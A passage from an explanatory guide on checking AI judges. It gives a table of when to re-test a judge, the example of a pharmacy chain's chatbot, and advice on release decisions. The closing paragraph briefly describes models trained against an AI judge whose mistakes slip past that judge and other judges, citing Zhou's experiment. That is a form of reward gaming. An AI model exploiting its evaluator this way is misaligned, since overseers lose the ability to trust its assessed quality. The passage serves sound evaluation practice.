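| New version of the judged system | Label a random sample of its outputs, including ones that the judge passed |
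| Training or selection with the judge's verdicts | Do the same, and add the newly found mistakes to the controls |
| New topic, language or type of user | Build a new calibration set and reconsider the limits |
| No known change | Continue the controls and audits, and repeat the full test on a fixed schedule |

The pharmacy chain's full test costs $4,000, so the chain could afford to repeat it after every update of the judge. New versions of the chatbot are harder because the calibration set has to include the new version's mistakes, which nobody knows on the day of its release. The chain could ask pharmacists to review all the new version's answers for the first few days, or release the new version to a small share of customers while collecting labels.

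A developer who uses an AI judge to train a model should not rely on the same judge to decide whether the model is ready for release. Switching to another AI judge gives only partial protection, because judges that were not used in the training also missed the mistakes in Zhou's experiment. To decide on release, the developer needs some evidence that the training could not influence, such as hidden tests or new labels from experts.
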